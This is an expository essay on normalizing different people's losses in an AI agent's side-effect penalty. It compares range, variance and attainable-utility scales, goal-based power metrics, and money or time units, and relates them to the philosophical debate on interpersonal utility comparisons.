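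At first, every rule for choosing among the stable divisions gives each driver half the charge. Hall and colleagues then multiply the first driver's costs by three, which doesn't change the set of stable divisions. The customary solution, in which both drivers face the same price for the scarce capacity, now gives the first driver 66%. The division with the lowest total cost also changes. The maximin rule gives the first driver as much as any stable division allows, because higher costs make that driver look worse off. Only the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the drivers' gains over a benchmark, still splits the charge equally. Hall and colleagues say that whether the change is desirable depends on whether the factor of three reflects a more urgent need, accurately measured or reported.

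They also state that adding up costs requires a common unit, and that comparing levels, as their maximin rule does, requires a common zero point as well. By the same reasoning, the maximin rule on losses needs only a common unit, because the zero point cancels out of a loss.

### Checking whether a choice depends on the normalizer

Hall and colleagues also varied the amount of charge available to two drivers with different needs. Above about 1.54 units there was enough for both, and all the rules gave the same division. The choice of normalizer matters only when people's interests conflict. If one action causes nobody a larger loss than another action and causes somebody a smaller loss, the sum rule favors it with any normalizer.

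Some conflicts have an obvious answer even without a precise common unit. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, proposed a continuum of assumptions between full comparability of people's welfare and none at all. In the model, as Pivato (2010) describes it in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, society adds up people's utilities using weights known only to lie within some set, and one outcome ranks above another if its total is higher for every allowed choice of weights. Some pairs of outcomes remain unranked. Sen's example was Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome would have had to outweigh the losses of all the other Romans for the fire to raise total welfare.

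A designer can apply the same idea by listing the normalizers that seem defensible and finding the best action under each. If the best action is always the same, the choice of normalizer doesn't matter for that decision. The three delivery routes fail this check because the agent harms Ana under two normalizers and Cara under the third. They would pass if the route past Ana lowered her value by less than 8 points instead of 20, because that route would then have the smallest penalty under range, variance and attainable-utility normalization.

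Under the sum rule, if an action has the lower penalty under each listed normalizer, it also has the lower penalty under any weighted average of their weights, because the difference between two penalties is linear in the weights. This isn't true under the maximin rule. Suppose one action makes Dina and Emil lose a point each, and another makes Faye lose a point. If the weights for Dina, Emil and Faye are 2, 1 and 1.9, or 1, 2 and 1.9, harming Faye has the smaller penalty, 1.9 against 2. But with the average of the two sets, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.9, harming Faye has the larger penalty, 1.9 against 1.5.

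When the normalizers lead to different answers, it would be a mistake to choose the most common one. Range, variance, the mean difference and the mean distance from the median all lead the agent past Ana, while attainable utility does not. Those four are hardly independent, because they all measure the spread of values over the same reference states, in which Ana's values run up to 1,000.

The list should also vary the other choices in the penalty. Paruolo and colleagues cite robustness tests for composite indices that change the aggregation method, the treatment of missing data and the variables included, as well as the weights. For a penalty, the reference set is an obvious choice to vary. If we compute each person's range over the states that person can reach unaided, Ben's normalized loss is the smallest, and the agent harms him. Each of the three people is now the one the agent harms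 under some defensible scale, and an agent that finds this should probably ask somebody.

The decision whether to act at all is harder to check, because the penalty weight has to change with the normalizer. With a task reward of 25, the agent takes the original action under the sum rule if the weight is below about 0.8 for raw losses, 60 for range, 15 for variance and 25 for attainable utility. If all four used the same weight, differences in the agent's decisions would mostly reflect the scale of the losses.

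### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have applied range, variance or attainable-utility normalization to a penalty on bystanders' losses. Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance normalization on moral theories, and Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on the agent's own goals.

The closest experiment is in *Policy Aggregation*, where Alamdari and colleagues look for one policy that serves several people with different rewards. In their simulation, an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at each step. Warehouses that go unvisited tend to have incidents, and each person loses points for incidents at the warehouses they care about. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, between 0.25 and 5 when there were five people, so that the rewards had different units. They then scored each person's outcome from 0,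 for that person's worst policy, to 1, for the best.

The policy with the highest sum of raw rewards almost ignored one person. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, this policy had a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means everybody does equally well. The index was 0.29 for the policy that maximized the worst-off person's raw reward, and about 0.02 for the policies chosen by two voting methods that use only each person's ranking of policies. With ten people who cared about random and often overlapping sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.20 and 0.21 for the two raw rules, and 0.06 and 0.10 for the voting methods. The raw sum may have produced less inequality there because a visit that helps one person often helps others too, although the number of people also changed.

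This is good evidence that arbitrary units can do harm, but not that normalization fixes the problem, because Alamdari and colleagues didn't compute the sum or the worst-off rule from normalized rewards. They used range normalization only to evaluate the results, so a range-normalized sum would have had an advantage by that measure. Their inspector also serves the people whose rewards it combines, and has no task of its own that it might pursue at their expense.

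In the shared-key experiment from *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues found that the first agent's behavior changes at caring coefficients of 0.011 and 1. The second agent's total ran from −123 points in its worst outcome to −25 in its best, a range of 98. By our calculation, range normalization, which divides the second agent's values by this range, would raise the two thresholds to about 1.09 and 98. Changing the unit of the second agent's rewards would then leave the thresholds unchanged.

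These grid worlds would suit a direct test of normalizers because nearly every agent in them loses one point per step, so the common unit is known. A researcher could multiply each bystander's rewards by a secret random factor, train agents with different normalizers, and count how often each agent makes the choice it would have made under the original rewards. The test would favor range and variance normalization if the bystanders' values had similar spreads, so the researcher would have to vary the spreads too. It would also show only how well a normalizer recovers a unit that everyone already accepted, and Ana, Ben and Cara have no such unit.

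## What each normalization assumes about comparing people

A bystander's choices do not reveal how large one of their points is compared with another person's. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it ran "in a like ratio in all directions" (reprinted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). Someone who felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Ben would have all of Ben's values multiplied by 1,000, but would make the same choices because they would weigh pleasures against pains in the same proportions. According to Narens and Luce (1983), economists who deny that we can compare people's utilities usually argue from principles like Jevons's.

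A normalizer therefore has to bring in a premise about people that their choices do not contain.

### What Robbins denied

Lionel Robbins, the best-known skeptic, argued in his 1932 essay on the nature of economics that no test can compare the size of one person's satisfaction with another's. He granted that we make such comparisons all the time, but the assumptions behind them vary widely across times and places, which he took as a sign that they are conventions. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* gives Robbins's example, the argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. This argument assumes that an extra pound matters less to the rich person, but a rich person could in principle enjoy it more.

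Many later writers thought Robbins had banned comparisons of utility between people. He rejected this reading in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), which set out to show how little practical difference the dispute made. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* collects the relevant passages. Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and thought that political calculations should nearly always treat people as equals. He asked only that economists who conclude that a policy raises welfare state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. That assumption comes from ethics, and no observation can establish it.

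In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to avoid the assumption. They proposed that economists could recommend a policy whenever the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Two years later Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. Ian Little objected in 1950 that recommending whatever passes is itself a value judgment, so the test does not avoid ethical judgments. It would also be a strange test for a side-effect penalty, because a robot that broke Ben's gate would receive no penalty if the people who benefited could have compensated him and still come out ahead, even if nobody paid him.

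Other critics thought that Robbins had set the standard of evidence too high. Lindley Fraser replied in 1932 that every study of society has to accept uncertain judgments. Terence Hutchison suggested in 1938 that we could define comparisons by how people react to the same stimuli, which anyone can observe. Ng (1997) argued that economists were right to prefer choices as evidence where choices are enough, but had gone too far in refusing to use anything else. These replies support looking at more than choices, but they do not help an agent that has learned its value functions from choices alone, because that agent is in the position Jevons described.

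### Levels, losses and fractions

The kind of comparison an agent needs depends on its rule for combining people's value functions. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* separates comparisons of levels, such as whether Dina is as well off as Emil, from comparisons of differences, such as whether Dina's loss is as large as Emil's.

Suppose an action lowers Dina's value from 10 to 6 and Emil's from 30 to 27. We can then change the numbers in various ways and see which conclusions survive:

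| Change to the numbers | Who has the larger loss | Who is worse off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dina (4 against 3) | Dina (6 against 27) |
| Everyone's values multiplied by 10 | Dina | Dina |
| 50 added to all of Dina's values | Dina | Emil |
| Dina's values halved | Emil | Dina |
| Everyone's values squared | Emil | Dina |

The sum rule and the maximin rule on losses need only a common unit, so the added 50 does not affect them but the halving does. The rule that looks at the worst-off person's level depends only on who is better off than whom, and needs no unit. Squaring everyone's values changes every loss but keeps the order of the levels, so it does not change this rule's choice when outcomes are certain. If the agent averages over chance outcomes, squaring the values can change its choice even under this rule.

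Dividing by attainable value works even if people's values start in different units, but each person's zero has to be meaningful, because the rule counts a fall to zero as a loss of 1.0 for everyone.

Without any of these comparisons, an agent has only each person's ranking of the states, and Arrow's theorem rules out any satisfactory way of combining those rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around this is to use more information than separate rankings, including comparisons between people.

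### The premise behind each normalizer

Each normalizer supplies the missing comparison by treating some feature of people's value functions as equal for everyone.

| Scale | Premise | Applied to Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Everyone's best and worst lives are equally far apart | Ana's rise from 0 to 1,000 is as large as Ben's from 0 to 1 |
| Variance | Everyone's preferences are equally strong on average | A typical difference between two states matters as much to Ana as to Ben |
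| Attainable utility | Losing the same fraction is equally bad for everyone | Ana's loss of all 40 points is as bad as Ben's loss of his one point |
| Raw learned values | People who choose equally consistently care equally | One point is the same size for both |

For Ana and Ben, at most one of these premises can be correct.

Range normalization assumes a precise version of Robbins's equal capacity for satisfaction, if capacity means the distance from a person's worst life to their best. It does not assume that everyone's worst life is equally bad, because the penalty uses only losses. Ana's worst life could be far worse than Ben's without changing either normalized loss. Variance normalization assumes a different precise version of equal capacity, in which the ordinary differences in people's lives are equal, so one person's best and worst lives can be further apart than another's.

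When an agent learns values with the consistency parameter β set to 1, a one-point gap between two options means that a person picks the better one 73% of the time. Adding up raw values therefore counts equally noticeable differences as equal across people, though the designer may not have intended this. It is close to an idea that Fleurbaey and Zuber trace to Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in 1881 that a "just noticeable difference" should count the same for everybody. Itzhak Gilboa and Rossella Argenziano revived the idea in 2017. Fleurbaey and Zuber warn that the comparability of people's perceptions is "far from obvious".

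All four scales also assume that differences in a person's learned values are differences in how well the person's life goes. Sevilla (2009) illustrates this assumption in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*. Suppose John likes his present circumstances exactly as much as a gamble with an 80% chance of his best outcome and a 20% chance of his worst. If he gambles so as to maximize his expected well-being, which John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the gap between his worst outcome and his present circumstances must be four times the gap between the present and his best. But John may hate gambling, and then the 80% partly reflects his caution. The axioms of expected utility do not include Bernoulli's hypothesis. Amartya Sen and John Weymark both objected that someone who equates utilities learned from gambles with well-being needs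 a separate argument for doing so.

### Testing the premises on hard cases

To see what goes wrong when a normalization's premise is false, suppose there is a true common scale of well-being that the agent cannot observe. An ordinary neighbor's reference states are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on this scale, and the neighbor is now at 60. The table shows how much one true point of loss counts for each of five other people, relative to one point lost by this neighbor. A correct normalization would give 1 for all five.

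| | True values | Now at | Range | Variance | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with few wants | 0 to 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A man who feels everything ten times as strongly | 0 to 1,000 | 600 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A dog with a narrower range of experience | 0 to 20 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A woman in chronic pain | −30 to 70 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A woman who can no longer leave her flat | 0 to 100 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

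The man with few wants and the sensitive man are both examples of Jevons's case. They make the same choices as the ordinary neighbor, but one feels the same events less strongly and the other more strongly. If the ordinary neighbor loses 2 points from a robot's noise, the man with few wants loses 0.2 and the sensitive man loses 20. Every normalizer makes the same event count equally for all three.

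A difference in scale is harder to dismiss between the dog and a person than between the two men. The designer may suspect that people differ only modestly in how much they can gain or lose, but has no similar reason to think that a dog's best and worst lives are as far apart as a person's. The designer could reasonably give the dog a smaller caring coefficient, but would then be making the comparison that the normalizer was supposed to provide.

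Chronic pain that lowers the value of every state by the same amount doesn't affect a woman's choices, since none of her options avoids it. It also has no effect on range or variance normalization. Attainable-utility normalization would double the weight of her losses if the agent somehow had information about the 30-point shift, but it would fail if the pain were bad enough to make her present value negative.

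Her case also changes if the reference set contains a cure, because the more she wants relief, the less the robot is penalized for an hour of sleep she loses. If one state in 100 is a life free of pain, worth 200 to her, her range is 230. Each point she loses then counts 0.43 times as much as the neighbor's point under range normalization, and about 0.85 times as much under variance normalization.

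The woman who cannot leave her flat has the neighbor's preferences but far fewer options. Attainable-utility normalization counts a point for her more than a point for someone at 60, which amounts to giving priority to the badly off. Range normalization can also give her more weight, if the designer computes the range only over the states she can still reach. If those run from 5 to 20, each of her points counts 6.7 times as much as the neighbor's. The result is similar if she has stopped caring about anything outside the flat, because her learned values then also have a narrow range. The agent cannot distinguish her resignation from the contentment of the man with few wants, although a designer might think that only she has a claim to extra protection.

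Raw learned values would score 1 in every row if all six bystanders made mistakes equally often when equal amounts were at stake. The method assumes this, and pain or tiredness is enough to make it false. If the woman in pain chooses like the hasty person in the earlier example, her losses count for about a quarter of what they should. The dog's losses could count for too much. If it picks a full bowl over an empty one 99% of the time, the full bowl is worth 4.6 points more to it. A person who picks the better of two flats 62% of the time loses only 0.49 points by getting the worse one, so the dog's loss counts about nine times as much. This is right if the person hardly cares which flat they get, but badly wrong if they do care and flats are just hard to judge.

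### Hausman's argument from the top and the bottom

Hausman (1995) argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, on one common view of well-being, range normalization is the only correct way to compare people. On this view, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whatever they feel about it.

If well-being is preference satisfaction, two people who are each at the top of their own ranking of everything they can conceive must be equally well off. Suppose instead that Jill and Ira are both at the top, but Ira is better off. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's, while she stays at the top. The two now have the same preferences, fully satisfied, so they must be equally well off, and Jill's position relative to Ira has improved. But her preferences were fully satisfied both before and after the change, so her well-being has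 not changed, and neither has his. To avoid this contradiction, we must say that they were equally well off from the start. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, where neither has any satisfied preferences.

Hausman's comparison needs numerical utilities to place people between the top and bottom of their preference rankings. An agent that knows only how people rank outcomes can tell whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but not where in between. Counting the outcomes above and below does not help, because there are infinitely many once we include gambles. If people's preferences over gambles give them utilities with an upper and a lower limit, each person's position is a fraction of the distance from bottom to top. Without such limits, everybody would be infinitely far from both ends.

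By this rule, Ben and Cara were as well off as possible before the agent acted, because each was at the top of their scale, while Ana was at 0.04. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived, a much broader range than the outcomes the agent could cause. He concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss then come out worse off. If Ana imagined a life worth 10,000, her position would fall to 0.004 and her loss of 20 would count as 0.002 instead of 0.02. People who can imagine terrible misery come out better off, and their losses also shrink.

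Hausman does not recommend the zero-one rule. He thinks it conflicts with our beliefs about who is better off, and that this is evidence against the preference view of well-being. If we need to compare people's well-being, and the preference view permits only implausible comparisons, then well-being must be something else. He agrees with critics such as Sen and Rawls that the rule is unfair or gives odd results, but blames the preference view. One commenter on a summary of the paper complained that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's. Another replied that this holds only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense, but accepted that the rule probably gives animals and humans the same weight, and similarly suggested that the fault might lie with utilitarianism.

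The existence of other normalizations does not fully answer Hausman. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord cite their own alternatives as proof that the zero-one rule is not the only way to compare the strength of preferences, which is correct mathematically. But under variance normalization, Cara's move from her worst outcome to her best counts five times as much as Ben's. Hausman would ask what Cara has five times as much of, if both of them go from having no preferences satisfied to having all of them satisfied. A defender of variance has to say that preferences differ in strength as well as in how fully they are satisfied. Hausman would object that this brings in a second idea of utility, but the idea is natural, and without it we could not distinguish the sensitive man from the man with few wants.

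In a critical note on the paper, Weintraub (1996) disputes his argument that the zero-one rule is the only option and his inference that a theory of well-being is bad if it leads to bad comparisons. She argues that this inference, if sound, would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. This is a serious objection, since a theory that equates well-being with pleasure also needs a way to compare different people's pleasures.

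Sevilla also objects to the preference view, using the example of John, who is depressed at his best outcome, and another person, who is happy at theirs. A theory that uses only choices must rate them as equally well off, even if we could read their minds. Its defenders cannot reply that nobody would be depressed at their best outcome, because that is a claim about mental states, which the theory was meant to avoid. Sevilla concludes that comparisons need people's evaluative attitudes, meaning how good or bad they find their lives, and proposes comparing these through the corresponding brain states. He leaves open whether anyone has a single overall attitude that such a measure could track. For a designer, the example shows that a mathematically exact normalizer can still miss what is wrong with someone's life.

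### Imagining being someone else

John Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that we compare people by imagining being each of them. An impartial observer, who has an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben, considers being Ana, with Ana's tastes and circumstances, and being Ben, with his. Economists call her rankings of these combinations of person and circumstances extended preferences. Suppose she can give one of them their best life instead of their worst. The range premise is true of Ana and Ben if she doesn't mind which one she chooses. It is false if she would rather improve Ana's life because Ben has little to gain or lose.

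The method yields a common scale only if different observers agree. Harsanyi assumed they would, because he thought people can use empathy to experience how well off others really are. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that this assumption has been much disputed, and that Matthew Adler has proposed replacing empathy with a form of sympathy. Sevilla objects that Harsanyi's approach requires perfect insight into other minds, and getting that insight was the original problem.

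Hausman asks whose preference is supposed to determine which of two people is better off. An observer might prefer to be Jill because Jill's life is nobler, even though Ira is better off. Another might prefer to be Ira because she believes he is better off, but we would still need to know whether her belief is true. Psychology could perhaps explain how circumstances produce preferences, but Hausman sees no evidence that could connect different people's preferences to one impersonal measure. An agent trained on many people's answers to "would you rather be Ana or Ben?" would face the same problem, because it would learn what the respondents believe about the two and could be wrong wherever they are.

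### Three ways to read a normalized loss

The hard cases depended on the assumption that there is a true scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that someone who normalizes may not be trying to find one. They distinguish three possible aims, and an objection that is decisive against one can be irrelevant to another. They leave open which aim, if any, is correct.

If normalization is meant as a **true comparison**, Ben's 0.3 and Ana's 0.02 measure how much the action really harms them. Every hard case then counts against the normalization, because a tenfold error in the loss of the man with few wants is a factual error. Its dependence on the reference set also counts against it. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a scale meant to show how things really compare should stay the same across decisions, and adding a burning building to Ana's reference states cannot halve her actual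 loss. Robbins's objection also applies, because the designer is making a factual claim that no choice can confirm. Hausman's argument supports this reading, but only for range normalization and only if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences.

A designer might instead believe that people's stakes really differ, and normalize anyway as a **fairness correction**. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a "utility monster", a person with preferences so strong that the group would always have to give way. It may be fair to scale down such a person's value function. The man with few wants is then no objection, because the method is meant to give him as much influence as his neighbors.

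This reading fits a vote better than it fits a penalty on harm. Suppose the robot must wake either the man who feels everything ten times as strongly or two ordinary neighbors. He would lose 20 true points, and the neighbors would lose 2 each. After normalization by range, variance or attainable utility, his loss counts the same as one neighbor's, so under the sum rule the robot wakes him. A designer who normalizes for fairness has decided to disregard his greater suffering, even though he was not demanding more than his share of anything. Normalization is easier to defend when the bystanders want different things from the robot than when it is about to hurt them.

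Fairness can also be a reason to choose a different normalizer. Someone who wants equal influence has a reason to normalize by range or variance. Someone who thinks fairness means more protection for people with less, such as the woman who can't leave her flat, has a reason to divide by attainable value. Neither view settles whether fairness requires giving the dog the same influence as a person.

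The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about whose loss is larger, and that normalization is a **convention** for reaching an acceptable decision. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with range voting, in which everyone scores the candidates on the same scale and nobody claims that the scores measure the same feelings. The table of hard cases doesn't count against a convention, because it compares each normalizer with a true scale, and on this view there isn't one. Another convention might have given Ana a different number, but that isn't an objection either.

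Whether or not a true scale exists, we have reason to reject a convention that leads the robot to carry a crate around in circles or lets a neighbor gain protection by exaggerating. The people a convention affects also need some reason to accept it. Voters accept the scoring scale by taking part and can complain about it before the count, but bystanders usually have not agreed to anything and may not know that an agent is normalizing their losses.

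The three bystanders would probably not agree on a normalization. Ana has a reason to reject range and variance normalization, which send the parcel past her, and Cara has a reason to reject attainable-utility normalization. They might settle on a rule if they had to choose before knowing which of the three they were, but then each would have to judge how bad it is to be Ana losing 20 points compared with being Cara losing 10, which is the comparison Harsanyi's observer has to make.

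## Units fixed by goals, shared goods or stated trade-offs

Range, variance and attainable-utility normalization all take the unit from a person's own value function. A designer can instead choose the unit before looking at any values, by picking something that occurs in everyone's life, such as a goal the person can reach, a dollar or an hour, and counting it the same for everyone. The designer can also state which losses to different people are equally bad.

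### Reaching a goal as the unit

Krakovna and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in side-effect research, called relative reachability, in 2018. It measures how easily the agent could reach each state of the world after its action, compared with the baseline. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, decreases as the path to it gets longer, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach it. The penalty is the average fall in reachability over all states.

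This measure uses no rewards, so it has no unit of reward. But it counts every state the same, so the penalty depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If a vase can only be whole or broken, breaking it makes one of the two states unreachable. If a whole vase can stand in any of nine places, breaking it makes nine of the ten states unreachable.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply a similar idea to many people at once. Their robot has no task of its own and is rewarded only for people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The robot does not try to learn which goals people actually have, because preferences change and behavior does not uniquely determine them. Heitzig and Potham cite a proof by Cao and colleagues for the point about behavior.

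A goal in their model is an event, such as Ana sitting in the garden at noon. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, and it can happen only once. Leaving discounting aside, the value of a state for that goal is therefore the probability that the person reaches it from there. The robot's reward follows in three steps:

1. For each person i and each possible goal g, the robot estimates Pᵢ(g), the probability that i would reach g by pursuing it.
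2. It adds these up as Xᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(g)^ζ. The person's power is log₂ Xᵢ, measured in bits.
3. Its reward at that moment is −(Σ Xᵢ^(−ξ))^η, where the sum runs over all people.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their experiment, which favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × 0.5² = 1. The exponent η is 1.1 and affects only how the robot trades one moment or one chance outcome against another. With ξ = 1, a person with k secure options adds 1/k to the sum the robot tries to keep small.

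| Secure options | Person's term | Increase in the term | Share of options lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | From 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| From 4 to 3 | From 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.08 | 25% |
| From 10 to 9 | From 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.01 | 10% |

Losing one option of two therefore counts six times as much as losing one of four, and 45 times as much as losing one of ten. If the robot divided each loss by what the person had before, as in attainable-utility normalization, the ratios would be 2 and 5. Both methods favor people who have little, but Heitzig and Potham's favors them much more strongly.

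They chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last real choice. Suppose the robot considers taking one of Dina's two options to benefit Emil, who already has at least two. Their terms add up to at most 1 beforehand. Afterwards Dina's term alone is 1, so no gain for Emil can make up for her loss. When people have many options, trades become possible, but taking one option from a person with k options requires giving at least two to someone else with k, or at least five to someone with 2k.

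Heitzig and Potham argue that keeping values between 0 and 1 prevents "utility monsters", people whose strong preferences would decide everything. But a person's term has no upper limit. Suppose Cara's life will turn out in one of 100 equally likely ways, whatever she does. Her X is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so her term is 100. If the robot halved the number of ways, her term would fall by 50. That would justify reducing 99 other people from two options to one, which raises each of their terms by 0.5.

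They tested the method in a small grid world where a locked door blocked one person from most of the places they might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which place the person wanted to reach. Because the world had only one person, the experiment did not test how the formula weighs people against each other.

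### When every goal counts alike

This approach replaces a normalizer with the assumption that every goal on the list is worth the same, both within one person's life and between people. Getting to a doctor therefore counts as much as having a green gate. Pain that does not change a person's options counts for nothing unless the designer lists freedom from pain as a goal.

The count also depends on how the designer divides a person's activities into goals. Suppose Ana and Ben have four secure goals each, one of Ana's is to sit in the garden, and the robot has to take either the garden from Ana or one goal from Ben. Each loss raises the sum by 0.083, so the penalty doesn't favor either choice. If the designer splits Ana's garden goal into sitting in the sun and sitting in the shade, losing the garden takes her from five goals to three and raises her term by 0.133, so the robot takes a goal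 from Ben. If the designer instead splits her trips to the library into reading there and borrowing books, losing the garden takes her from five goals to four and raises her term by only 0.05, so the robot takes the garden.

A split goal's weight also depends on whether the person controls which half they reach. Suppose the designer splits sitting in the garden into sitting there while the number of pigeons on the roof is odd and sitting there while it is even. Ana can reach each half with a probability of only 0.5. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.5, so the goal counts half as much as before. The table shows what happens if the designer splits all four of Ben's goals and nobody else's, and Ben then loses one of the original four.

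| How the designer lists Ben's goals | X before | X after | Increase in Ben's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 4 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Each split in two, and Ben can choose which | 8 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Each split in two by chance | 2 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

One way of splitting Ben's goals halves the weight of his loss, and the other doubles it. Changing the unit did the same to his learned values, so the weight still depends on an arbitrary choice, now about how to list his goals instead of which unit to use.

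Heitzig and Potham reduce this problem in two ways. They define goals as events because goals defined as single states would change whenever the robot's model of the world became more detailed. They also want to derive the list from general models of what people might want, such as language models, instead of data about each individual. A shared list rules out the extreme case in the table, but splitting the garden still matters more to those who can enter it.

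A list from a language model may also contain many versions of the same goal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training language models on people's comparisons of answers. Adding near-copies of one answer can change the learned scores of the others. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but slightly reworded answers are harder to detect.

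A designer can correct for this by weighting each goal, so that if a goal is split in two, each half gets half the weight. In Heitzig and Potham's example of such weights, a robot divides money between two people, and it still divides the money equally when very specific goals count for less, or more, than general ones. But the two people have identical lists of goals. When lists differ, someone has to decide how much Ana's garden counts against Ben's gate, and the weights are then caring coefficients for goals.

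Choice errors have a new effect in this method. The robot assumes that people sometimes pick the wrong option, and more often when there are many. If each option serves a different goal, the number of options that gives a person the most power is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β is the person's consistency. For the careful person who picks the better of two options 88% of the time, this comes to about six options. For the hasty person, who does so 62% of the time, it is below one, so the robot would leave that person no choice at all. It would in effect conclude that the person is better off without a decision, which is a doubtful thing to infer from tiredness or a badly lit screen.

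### Money and time

A designer can also express every loss in a good that everyone uses, by dividing it by what one more dollar is worth to that person:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / (increase in Vᵢ from one more dollar)

Dividing a person's loss by the value they place on a dollar cancels their unit, and any constant added to all their values cancels too. The agent needs a value function that covers money, which it might learn by watching people pay for quieter flats or faster trains. If a dollar is worth 2 points to Ana, 0.01 to Ben and 0.1 to Cara, then losses of 20, 0.3 and 10 points become $10, $30 and $100, and Cara's loss makes up most of the total.

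The premise that a dollar is equally good for everyone is false because people differ in wealth. Ana's dollar may be worth 2 points because she has so few dollars. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the income. If Ana were ten times richer, her dollar would be worth 0.2 points, and the same loss of 20 points would count as $100 instead of $10. A penalty in dollars therefore steers the robot toward harming poorer people rather than richer ones. Kaldor and Hicks's test, whether the winners could compensate the losers, has the same bias because it also adds up gains and losses in money.

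Time is already the unit in most of Alamdari and colleagues' grid worlds, where each step subtracts a point. It is less fair than it looks, because everyone has 24 hours a day but people differ in how many of those hours are free. Suppose a robot's noise is equally bad for three neighbors, and each would give up 1% of a year's income or 10% of a day's free time to avoid it.

| | Income | Free time per day | Loss in money | Loss in time |
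|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | $10,000 | 2 hours | $100 | 12 minutes |
| Emil | $100,000 | 2 hours | $1,000 | 12 minutes |
| Faye | $10,000 | 10 hours | $100 | 60 minutes |

If the robot has to disturb one of them, it never disturbs Emil when it counts in money and never disturbs Faye when it counts in time. Dina, who is short of both money and time, gets the least protection under either unit.

The designer can correct for income by multiplying each person's loss in dollars by a weight. If the value of money is logarithmic, the weight is one divided by income, and the three losses come out equal. But if a dollar loses value faster than that as income rises, so that it is worth a hundredth as much to Emil as to Dina, his loss of $1,000 should count for a tenth of her $100. Choosing between these two assumptions means judging how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich, a question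 Robbins said no observation could settle.

Large losses raise a further problem, because the amount a person would pay to avoid a loss is limited by their wealth and differs from the amount they would accept as compensation. Suppose Dina has $10,000, the value of her money is again logarithmic, and she stands to lose something worth one point on that scale. She would pay up to $6,321 to keep it but would want $17,183 to give it up. For small losses the two amounts are nearly the same. For large ones, the designer has to decide whether the bystander has a right to be left alone. If so, the higher figure is appropriate.

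### Trade-offs that the designer states

A caring coefficient makes explicit how much one person's value counts, but it means little while the unit is unknown. The designer can avoid this problem by judging events directly. Suppose the designer decides that the action's effect on Ana is as bad as its effect on Ben. Ana loses 20 points and Ben 0.3, so the ratio of Ana's normalizer to Ben's must be 20/0.3, or about 67. If the agent later relearns Ben's values on a scale a thousand times larger, his loss from the same event becomes 300, and the agent recalculates the ratio. The judgment stays the same because it is about what happens to Ben, whatever scale his values are on.

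Two such judgments are enough to put three people on a common scale, and a third can serve as a check. If the designer also finds Cara's loss of 10 as bad as Ana's loss of 20, then Cara's loss is as bad as Ben's. If the designer, asked directly, calls Cara's loss twice as bad as Ben's, at least one of the three judgments is wrong. Range and variance normalization offer no such check, because their ratios are always consistent, whether or not anyone would agree with them.

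### Asking people

Researchers can ask a group instead of relying on one designer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, did this for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They object to the usual method of asking which of two patients should get an organ, because it confuses what people want from the system with the means of getting it. Their participants compared two possible results of the whole system, each described by six measures such as life-years gained per heart and the distance hearts travel. Participants could also answer that the two were too close to call.

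The 26 participants came from academic communities and needed about 40 comparisons each. A computer program chose each comparison to rule out as many remaining sets of weights as possible. Ten further random comparisons tested the learned weights. A participant's weights predicted 76% of their answers, or 80% excluding cases the participant had found too close to call. Language models that had seen the participants' written explanations did no better.

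The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the average weights. They compared it with the current US policy in a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019.

| Measure | Average weight | Current policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
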